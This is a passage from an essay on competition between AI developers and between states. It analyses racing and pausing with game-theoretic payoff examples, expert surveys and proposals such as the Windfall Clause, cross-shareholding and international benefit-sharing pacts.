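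The researchers had predicted that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Participants who were behind also seemed more willing to take risks, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

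These patterns fit the idea that rivals make each other less careful, but the researchers looked for them after their original predictions failed, so someone should repeat the experiment. The number of competitors was also the same throughout, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. An AI developer would share the harm from a disaster with everyone else and so has less reason to be careful, which makes the results more worrying.

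In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. One of the 24 risks the experts rated was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race to build AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

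On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and about a 7% chance if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Many events could cross the financial threshold without coming close to loss of control.

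I would not lean heavily on the exact figures.

The participants were AI risk specialists with no proven forecasting record. Some had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The survey shows that many informed people find the mechanism plausible, but not that it has already made developers careless.

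### How AI companies have behaved

Press reports describe companies rushing tests of their systems. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, though the company denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient, which may well be true, and shorter tests aren't always worse. The reports are better evidence that schedules were under pressure than that the tests missed any particular danger.

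OpenAI also held back its language model GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice. It trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and later explained that it did not want to accelerate AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly gained a huge number of users. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and said that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed by then.

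Both companies had competitors, so competition clearly leaves some room for caution. But nobody can observe how careful they would have been without rivals. OpenAI probably lost little money by delaying, since it was not yet selling its language models. Anthropic may have given up a chance to reach the public first, but OpenAI did so anyway a few months later, and Anthropic's restraint ended soon afterwards. Both cases also come from a time when much less money was at stake. Giving up a lead for a year now, to avoid a danger that fell mainly on other people, would be a harder test of a developer's caution.

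### Whether secrecy slows the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik replied that they would not share what they learned about making AI more capable either. Rivalry might therefore slow AI development as well as make AI less safe, and Tomasik was unsure which effect would be larger.

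The objection is serious because speed may matter more than how much a company spends on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance to 53.6%. A shared rule that stretches the period to 69 months lowers it to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these numbers show how the model works and are not forecasts.

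Rivals also have the most reason to hide discoveries that would help others overtake them. They have less reason to hide a method that would stop a competitor from causing a disaster, since the disaster would hurt them too. If so, rivalry would slow the spread of capability advances more than that of safety methods, which strengthens Tomasik's point.

But sharing also changes how hard companies try. Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the 69-month pace. No company could gain a lead by racing, and each would bear the full danger added by its own research, because its discoveries would immediately make everyone's systems more powerful. Secrecy slows the spread of ideas, but it also drives the race by giving companies hope of a lead.

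Gan accepts that real companies fall well short of this ideal. They publish late, keep some research private, and may worry about helping foreign rivals. Partial sharing could even combine the drawbacks of both arrangements. If a leader shares last year's discoveries but keeps this year's private, its rivals catch up while companies still have an incentive to get ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead means less safety.

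Tomasik's objection therefore counts against some kinds of cooperation more than others. Rivals could share safety methods but keep capability advances to themselves, although a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful. They could also make a pact like the one *The IAEA Solution* models, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology.

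## When rivals hold back out of self-interest

Premise 2 is that rivals can agree on restraint and keep to it. This is easiest when each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, because then nobody has to force them. In the payoff example, whether A and B prefer this depends on how dangerous racing is.

### How dangerous racing has to be

Let d be the chance of disaster if anyone races. If both sides pause, each can still expect 50. A side that races while its rival pauses wins the prize of 100 with probability 0.9 if there is no disaster, so it can expect 90(1 − d). This is less than 50 when d is above 4/9, or about 44%, so pausing becomes the best reply to a rival that pauses, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

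But mutual racing remains stable. If B races, A gets 50(1 − d) by racing and 10(1 − d) by pausing, so A does better by racing unless disaster is certain. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Racing alone | Both racing | Pausing alone | How sure a side must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76.5 | 42.5 | 8.5 | Racing is better even if it is certain |
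| 50% | 45 | 25 | 5 | 80% |
| 75% | 22.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 27% |

For example, if the chance of disaster is 50%, a side that is 80% sure its rival will pause has an expected payoff of 41 whether it pauses or races. As racing becomes more dangerous, a side needs less trust in its rival for pausing to be worthwhile.

The 44% threshold is high, but the example treats a disaster as no worse than losing. If a disaster lowers each side's payoff by a further L, pausing is the best reply to pausing once d exceeds 40/(90 + L). With L at 310, a 10% chance of disaster is enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* analyzes a simpler game, in which a lone builder always wins and nobody gains if both sides pause. The threshold in that game is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

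The post's author thinks nine times is a conservative figure, since disaster probably means extinction. Leaders may weigh this differently. One reader replied that someone in power might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

### When the other side is already racing

A worse disaster gives A no more reason to hold back if B is going to race anyway. Both of A's options then carry the same chance of the same loss, so L cancels out and A still gains 40(1 − d) by racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". In Tan's model, rivals sometimes deploy AI even when they expect a loss, and they do so under a wider range of conditions as disaster gets worse. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not stop the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

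The result assumes that one side's restraint does not make the race safer. The researcher Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that the game could change depending on, among other things, how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. Suppose L is 100 and a lone racer has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If a second racer raises the chance above about 63%, A does better to pause even while B races. Mutual racing is then no longer stable, even if the two sides don't trust each other. The chance could rise in this way if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues considered.

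Abraham and colleagues also extend their model to rivals that can respond to each other over time, choosing again in every round until one of them builds AGI. In the payoff example with a 15% chance of disaster, suppose A and B choose once a year, see afterwards what the other did, and both race forever if either cheats. A country that cheats gets 76.5 if AGI arrives that year and 42.5 if it arrives later, compared with 50 from continued pausing. Cheating is therefore worse on average than pausing if AGI has less than about a 22% chance of arriving in any one year.

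Restraint can be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as advanced AI is far enough away for a later race to be a real punishment for defecting. Abraham and colleagues likewise find cooperation easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. This is a reason to reach an agreement early, and to worry about one that still depends on the threat of retaliation when the AI is nearly ready.

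### Is superintelligence a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Both assumptions come from people who want the United States to race. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either one, but argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid of the race.

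The argument begins with the risk of war, since a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before the rival finishes. An American project could avoid this danger if other states didn't realize what superintelligence meant, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It could also avoid it by staying secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then they would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no time for caution.

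The same assumptions make loss of control more worrying. A system that could defeat every army would be very dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Slow progress would give other states time to keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. That would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of an American project meant to protect democracy could use the system to dominate their own country and destroy its democracy.

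Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same.

This last step needs more argument, because mutual racing is bad for both sides in a prisoner's dilemma as well. The outcome depends on whether a state would rather build superintelligence alone than join in mutual restraint, and a lone builder has no competitor forcing it to hurry. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer restraint. In the payoff example, the chance has to reach 44%, or 10% if disaster is bad enough.

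This argument depends heavily on their assumption that states care only about survival. Such a state has little to gain from superintelligence if its rival isn't building any, so even a small risk could deter it. A government that also wants wealth or dominance has more to gain. Grace adds that the people making the decisions may have different interests from everyone else. Whether Meta beats Microsoft could matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved, even if it may not matter to most of us. Similarly, a leader who expects to control the superintelligence may not see concentrated power as a danger.

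Katzke and Futerman also illustrate the dilemma with a table of payoffs, but the numbers don't fit their description. Read in the usual way, the table makes holding back the best choice even if the other state builds. Swapping the payoffs for the two cases where only one state builds fixes this. Each state then gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Payoffs like these support their view that inspections needn't be perfect.

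Another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build. The trust required thus ranges from 11% to 90%, depending on payoffs that nobody has measured. If the race is a trust dilemma, an agreement could last once both sides believed in it, but we still wouldn't know how hard it would be to get there.

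### Four possible outcomes between two states

Roussel and colleagues try to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a disaster, where W is the winner's advantage. The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.

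Their fourth variable is technological uncertainty, which they describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the states always wins, so the variable works more like luck. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and a winner that paused has none. This differs from the payoff example, where anyone's racing endangers everybody. Here a state can make the world safer by pausing alone, because it may still win. The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

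- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, the two states are in a stag hunt.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states, with the harm from a disaster measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Cost at which mutual pausing becomes stable | Cost at which mutual racing stops being stable |
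|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, the states race if the harm from disaster is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they need to trust each other to pause, and above 8.9 they pause even without trust. Reducing the winner's advantage, which benefit sharing might do, makes pausing easier. So does more uncertainty, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

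When one state is ahead, the laggard is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both states pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning. If it races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance rises to 38%. The frontrunner is willing to pause whatever the laggard does once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

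The results depend somewhat on the assumed 15% risk, which the surveys behind it don't really measure. For evenly matched states in the top row of the table, a 5% risk would raise the threshold for stable pausing from 1.6 to 2.9, and a 30% risk would lower it to 0.6. But people disagree far more about how bad a disaster would be. Pausing would be stable at any of these risks for someone who thinks extinction is nine times as bad as victory is good, but at none of them for a government that regards the whole idea as science fiction.

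### Whether governments are becoming more worried

Roussel and colleagues recognize that governments act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perceived danger is rising. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The Biden administration ordered developers to share the results of safety tests. At Bletchley Park in Britain, twenty-eight countries signed a declaration about the risks of AI, and several governments later set up AI safety institutes.

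This shows that concern spread quickly in 2023, but not that it kept growing. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Most of the opinion polls that Roussel and colleagues cite were taken only once, so they can't show a trend. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and its allies, though a moratorium would also require China to be worried. A government also sacrifices much less by signing a declaration than by giving up a lead.

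There are more recent signs of concern. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and notes that Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

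An executive could sincerely make these remarks in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so they don't show which one the companies are in.

### Keeping to a safe pace

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government making them. Each company can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. If time is in years, a company that races gains one unit of capability a year. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1.

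There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a hazard λ, the rate at which a disaster might strike and permanently end their profits. In the full model, the hazard can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety, but in the simplest case it is constant above the threshold.

A company's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's. Each company's profits therefore grow at a rate of α − β a year if both race, and g(α − β) if both move at the safe pace.

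Suppose both companies start at the safety threshold with yearly profits of 1, and discount future profits at a rate r. Profits that grow at a rate k forever are worth 1/(r − k) today, provided r is larger than k. Joint pacing is therefore worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

A constant risk of losing everything works like extra discounting, so joint racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels out, leaving

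λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down. If α − β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, the hazard must be at least 0.1 a year, which means about a 10% chance of disaster in the first year and 63% within ten years.

Companies would accept a lot of danger before slowing down. At a hazard of 0.05, they would rather race, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be 39%, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

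### When racing and pacing are both stable

Permanent pacing can be stable only above this cutoff, because below it either company can do better by racing. Racing may also be stable above the cutoff. If a company is slightly ahead, at the safety threshold, and its rival always races, then by slowing to the safe pace it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α a year and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. This is worth doing only if the hazard λ is greater than (1 − g)α. At a higher hazard, the leader would slow down even though its rival keeps racing, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

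If α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and g is 0.5, pacing is stable at hazards of 0.1 and above, and racing is stable up to 0.15. Between 0.1 and 0.15, the companies could settle into either. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, pacing still becomes stable at 0.1, but racing remains stable up to 0.3. Companies that do more damage to each other's profits can therefore get stuck in a race over a wider range of hazards.

Faster safety research helps in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes stable at a hazard of 0.04 instead of 0.1, because the companies have less growth to give up. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could backfire in their model, where it made a reckless option less dangerous. Here it raises the level of capability that companies can reach safely.

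The pacing strategy is fairly forgiving. A company that is behind races to catch up, and the leader eventually slows down to let it. Once they are level, both move at the safe pace if they are at the threshold, or pause until safety catches up if they are a little above it.

If the companies are far above it, they keep racing. A pause doesn't remove the danger from existing systems, so during a long one the companies would lose profits while remaining exposed to disaster. If α − β is 0.2, g is 0.5, r is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.12, for example, they would pause only if safety could catch up within about five months. This is discouraging if AI is already well ahead of what people know how to control, because companies that would have kept to a safe pace from the start may not be willing to return to one.

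### Hidden progress

Companies can sustain a slower pace by threatening to race if anyone cheats, but secrecy weakens that threat. Fudenberg and Koh measure secrecy by the delay between when a company develops a system internally and when it deploys the system and its rival finds out. A lead built during this delay is permanent, since both companies race at the same speed afterwards.

In the region where racing and pacing are both stable, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With α at 0.3, β at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the longest tolerable delay is about 2.4 years. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.4, it is about six months, because a secret lead is worth more when it does more damage to the rival. But if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any delay.

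The problem may be worse than in the model, which assumes that a hidden system creates no danger until the company deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Placing outside evaluators inside companies, or revealing internal progress in other ways, would shorten the delay.

In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, each of two companies can only choose when to stop for good, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. Each would like both to stop but doesn't want to be first, because it would fall behind until its rival noticed. If the companies take long enough to notice each other stopping, racing forever can be stable, and disaster is then certain.

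Doubts about the rival make this worse. Fudenberg and Koh suppose each company thinks the other may be the type that never stops. If trust is very low, both race until there is a disaster. At intermediate levels, they may stop together or race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a company then loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

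### More rivals and different beliefs

Most of these models have only two players. In the payoff example with a 50% chance of disaster, A had to be 80% sure that B would pause. With four independent rivals and the same payoffs, A would need to be about 95% sure that each one would pause to be 80% sure that they all would. Fudenberg and Koh argue that even with more players, companies can all stop if everyone can see immediately when one stops, because each can then stop knowing that the rest will follow. This also requires every company to know that the others are rational.

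The models also treat a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces elections every four years, and that a policy good for the country in the long run may be bad for the party in power. They add that the race might not end when somebody wins, since the loser could still build its own superintelligence.

The most serious omission may be disagreement about the danger, because the less worried side can start a race that the more worried side feels forced to join. Suppose A thinks racing carries a 60% chance of disaster and B thinks the chance is 20%. A would pause if B did, but B expects a payoff of 72 from racing alone and only 50 from mutual pausing, so it races. A then does better by racing too, even though it thinks the race will probably end in disaster.

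A is right to expect B to race, so more trust wouldn't help. A would have to change B's mind about the danger or change what B stands to gain. Abraham and colleagues likewise say that cooperation between the United States and China depends on a shared assessment of the risks. Joint research on AI safety could help create one, if each government believed the results.

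## Sharing the gains from AI to weaken the race

Even if B isn't worried about the danger, A can change what B stands to gain by racing. Benefit sharing does this by giving others a claim on the income, technology or access that advanced AI yields. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that the largest reward in a technological race goes to the first company. Developers would have less reason to cut corners if coming second were nearly as rewarding.

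### How large the loser's share must be

Suppose that in the original payoff example, with its 15% chance of disaster, A and B make a binding promise that the winner will give the loser 40 of the 100. If both pause, each still expects 50, because each is as likely to pay as to receive. A side that races alone now expects

0.85 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40) = 49.3.

This is slightly less than 50, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt.

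If the winner promises the loser T, a lone racer expects 76.5 − 0.68T, which falls to 50 when T is about 39. The side that paused expects 8.5 + 0.68T. Two racers get 42.5 each whatever T is, so mutual racing remains stable until pausing alone also yields 42.5. That happens only when T is 50 and winning is worth no more than losing.

| Promised to the loser | Racing alone | Pausing alone | How sure a side must be that its rival will pause |
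|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | Racing is better even if it is certain |
| 40 | 49.3 | 35.7 | 91% |
| 45 | 45.9 | 39.1 | 45% |
| 50 | 42.5 | 42.5 | No trust needed |

A promise of 40 only just works, and a little more generosity greatly reduces the trust required.

Sharing can also help when the two sides disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 60% and B puts it at 20%. With a promise of 35, B expects 49.6 from racing alone, so it would pause if it trusted A to pause, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed. If B put the chance at only 5%, the promise would have to be about 47.

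The promise would also reduce enmity, at least the part that comes from losing the money. With a 60–40 split, losing is worth two-thirds as much as winning, which lowers enmity from 1 to 1/3. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, with a lead of 0.2, this would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%.

This works only if the winner pays. If the sides think the chance of payment is only 50%, a promise of 40 is worth 20 and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a promise of half the prize fails if the chance of payment is below about 78%.

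### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies legally commit to giving away part of any extremely large profits they earn. The companies would commit before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. The amount depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, profits are divided into bands, and each band's rate applies only to the profits within it.

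| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when the world might produce $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, or roughly 10% of its profits.

Signing is cheap for a company that will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in 2010 dollars for a company with a 1% chance of reaching and sustaining that level of profit, after discounting future payments at 10% a year, though their stated assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash. Today's leading AI companies are much more likely to make enormous profits than the company in this example, so signing would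 cost them more.

American courts generally let managers give company money away if the decision was reasonable when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Windfall Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew when Facebook granted the options what they would be worth. A signatory might still use accounting tricks to avoid payment or break its word, and O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the clause alone could prevent this.

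The clause would do less to weaken the race than to reduce unemployment and inequality, two of the problems it is meant to address. Its money goes to humanity in general, so a company that loses the race gets little of it. If the winner in the payoff example gave 40 to outsiders instead of to the loser, mutual pausing would be worth 30 to each side and racing alone 45.9. Every payoff would be 40% lower, so racing would be as tempting as before. The gift would help somewhat if a disaster harmed the racers beyond the loss of the prize, since they would be risking that harm for a smaller reward.

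Rival governments might respond more to sharing than rival companies would, because their citizens could receive some of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that sharing the benefits across borders could reduce competition between countries. But the rates are low for this purpose, since a company would have to earn about 29% of gross world product before it gave away 39% of its profits, the share needed in the payoff example. A rival country would receive only part of the money given away.

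### Owning part of a rival

Rivals could also buy shares in each other before either had won. If A and B each owned 39% of the other, the loser would have a claim on 39% of the winner's value. Ordinary company law would protect that claim, so neither would have to rely on the other's promise to share later.

AI companies already have financial ties, though investors and suppliers created those ties for other reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI after the company's restructuring at roughly 27%, worth $135 billion. If A and B in the payoff example each owned 27% of the other, mutual pausing would be stable only if racing carried at least a 27% chance of disaster. Microsoft's stake also gives OpenAI no share in Microsoft's success.

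ProMarket reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and its competitor xAI, and that SpaceX has a deal to supply computing power to Anthropic. SpaceX bought xAI this year, so it now earns money from a rival's growth. Many investment funds own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but an analyst in *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* says each investor's stake is too small to give it much influence.

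Large stakes would raise a legal problem, because a company that profits from its competitor's success has less reason to compete. The arrangement is meant to reduce competition over who can skip safety tests, but it may also reduce competition on price and quality. Tech Policy Press argues that existing cross-holdings preserve the appearance of competition while the industry consolidates. ProMarket asks whether Nvidia could favor the AI companies it partly owns over its other customers.

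Shares would offer less protection between hostile countries. If an American company were about to build superintelligence, a Chinese shareholder could hardly count on the American government to respect its claim.

### Sharing between countries

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes an arrangement between governments, called NPT+, that is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powerful states would keep the technology and agree on rules for using it. They would compensate the states that went without it, much as the nuclear treaty offers help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

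The paper suggests that states are more willing to limit a race while they don't know who will win it. A state that becomes confident it will win has less to gain from a deal that protects losers. This favors promising early to share the gains, as the Windfall Clause does.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that member states regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The countries that stood to gain most from AI would fund benefits for other members, especially poorer ones. Recipients could choose among cash, subsidized use of AI models, computing power to run the models, and help in adapting them to local needs. They would not have to wait for a windfall to receive these benefits.

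A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI models. The United States and its allies could make this threat because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

A smaller promised payment can discourage racing if the winner pays the loser only when the loser has paused. In the payoff example, this condition lowers the promise needed to make mutual pausing stable from 39 to about 35, and the promise at which mutual racing stops being stable from 50 to about 44. However, applying the condition requires someone to know who raced.

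O'Keefe warns that a country might accept computing hardware and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), then leave the agreement and keep them. Sharing would then have created a new competitor. One way to reduce this danger is to let other countries use a system over the internet while it stays on its owner's computers. The owner could then cut off a country that left the agreement. But the other countries would have to trust the owner not to cut them off for some unrelated reason, and they might prefer to build their own AI.

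The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States help partners in the Gulf and elsewhere build data centres, with safeguards to keep those partners from overtaking the United States in computing power. This could win allies, but it is a poor offer to a country that wants to be America's equal.

China is the most important rival, and O'Keefe leaves open whether it could join. The threat of expulsion would be weak if China learned to make enough advanced chips itself. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also treats benefit sharing as a way to attract countries to a safety coalition, but it does not propose a specific agreement because future AI and regulation are so uncertain.

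At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization whose aims would include technology sharing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, considers the new institution more significant than the fairly familiar proposals that came with it. It also notes that the United States is publicly committed to winning the race. Neither the Chinese proposal nor the existing stakes in AI companies commits the winner to paying a rival it has beaten.

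Such a promise would run into the commitment problem, because a winner strong enough to ignore everyone else could stop paying. RAND has modelled how a temporary lead could become a lasting one through gaps in technology, hardware, capital and the use of AI across the economy. The threat of expulsion from Chips for Peace wouldn't restrain the United States if it controlled the chips. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check powerful members. For now, the United States also depends on Taiwan to make its best chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, but that dependence could end if advanced AI helped the United States build the whole supply chain at home.

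### Knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency and proposes a way to hold the leader to an agreement during the race. In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. The first to reach an unknown threshold gains a lasting advantage, but research sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older, tested one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both resume racing.

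Sharing knowledge would work better than paying cash, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. A laggard that accepted yearly payments and stopped its research would fall further behind, until it was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying. The laggard could foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader instead made a single large payment at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

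When advanced AI is very valuable, the pact may work only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three discoveries ahead would rather stop sharing, so the pact holds only when the gap is two discoveries. Higher stakes can make an agreement easier in this model, because the leader has more to fear from a rival close behind. But if ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough, both states race whatever the gap.

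The pact works because the laggard remains a competitor, which partly answers the worry that sharing creates competitors. But if the pact collapses, the leader may face a rival that would otherwise have given up.

The pact also ends when the leader reaches advanced AI, and the leader doesn't share its final discovery. Until then, the laggard gets safer progress and a share of the benefits. That might satisfy a state that mainly wants better medicine and faster growth, but a state that expects the winner to dominate it would still have a reason to race or to attack.

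### Building it together

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should get advanced AI at the same time, so that neither has to depend on the other's generosity afterwards. A trained AI model is computer code, which costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could let its rival catch up immediately. But a simple promise to share wouldn't be credible, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one.

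They therefore propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would fund the new lab heavily enough to make it the best in the world. Each country would get its own version of the lab's models, and the two countries would split the computing power to run them roughly equally. As long as the lab stayed ahead of all others, each country would know it had the best AI available.

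Keeping the lab ahead is difficult because either government could copy its work and improve it in secret, perhaps with researchers trained there. The arrangement removes the need to trust a future winner, but each side must still believe that the other has no hidden programme.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that companies and governments would feel less pressure to race if several of them could easily oversee one AI system together. Developers might, for example, design the system to take account of the beliefs and values of more than one user. Unlike a share of the income, this would give a rival some say over how people use the first powerful AI. But two governments with conflicting goals, such as over Taiwan, could not both get what they want from a shared system.

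### Whether abundance makes sharing easier

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argued that cooperating would then be a safer way to become better off than fighting. In a 2024 essay of the same name, he works through the argument for two sides that start with equal wealth. He values wealth on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling is worth the same to its owner.

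If two sides start with equal wealth and the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split multiplies each side's wealth by 1,000. A side that takes 90% instead multiplies its own by 1,800. On a logarithmic scale, these gains are worth about 6.9 and 7.5, so most of the benefit comes from getting a substantial share. Trying to take 90% is therefore worse than splitting equally if it carries more than about an 8% chance of a conflict that leaves both sides where they started. If total wealth grows by only 50%, it is worse only when the chance of such a conflict exceeds 59%.

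On this scale, as the essay notes, the difference between a 50% share and a 90% share doesn't shrink as the prize grows. The essay argues that most people who were about to become enormously rich either way would care less about the difference than the logarithm implies. Even without that assumption, a larger prize makes the gamble worse because there is more to lose.

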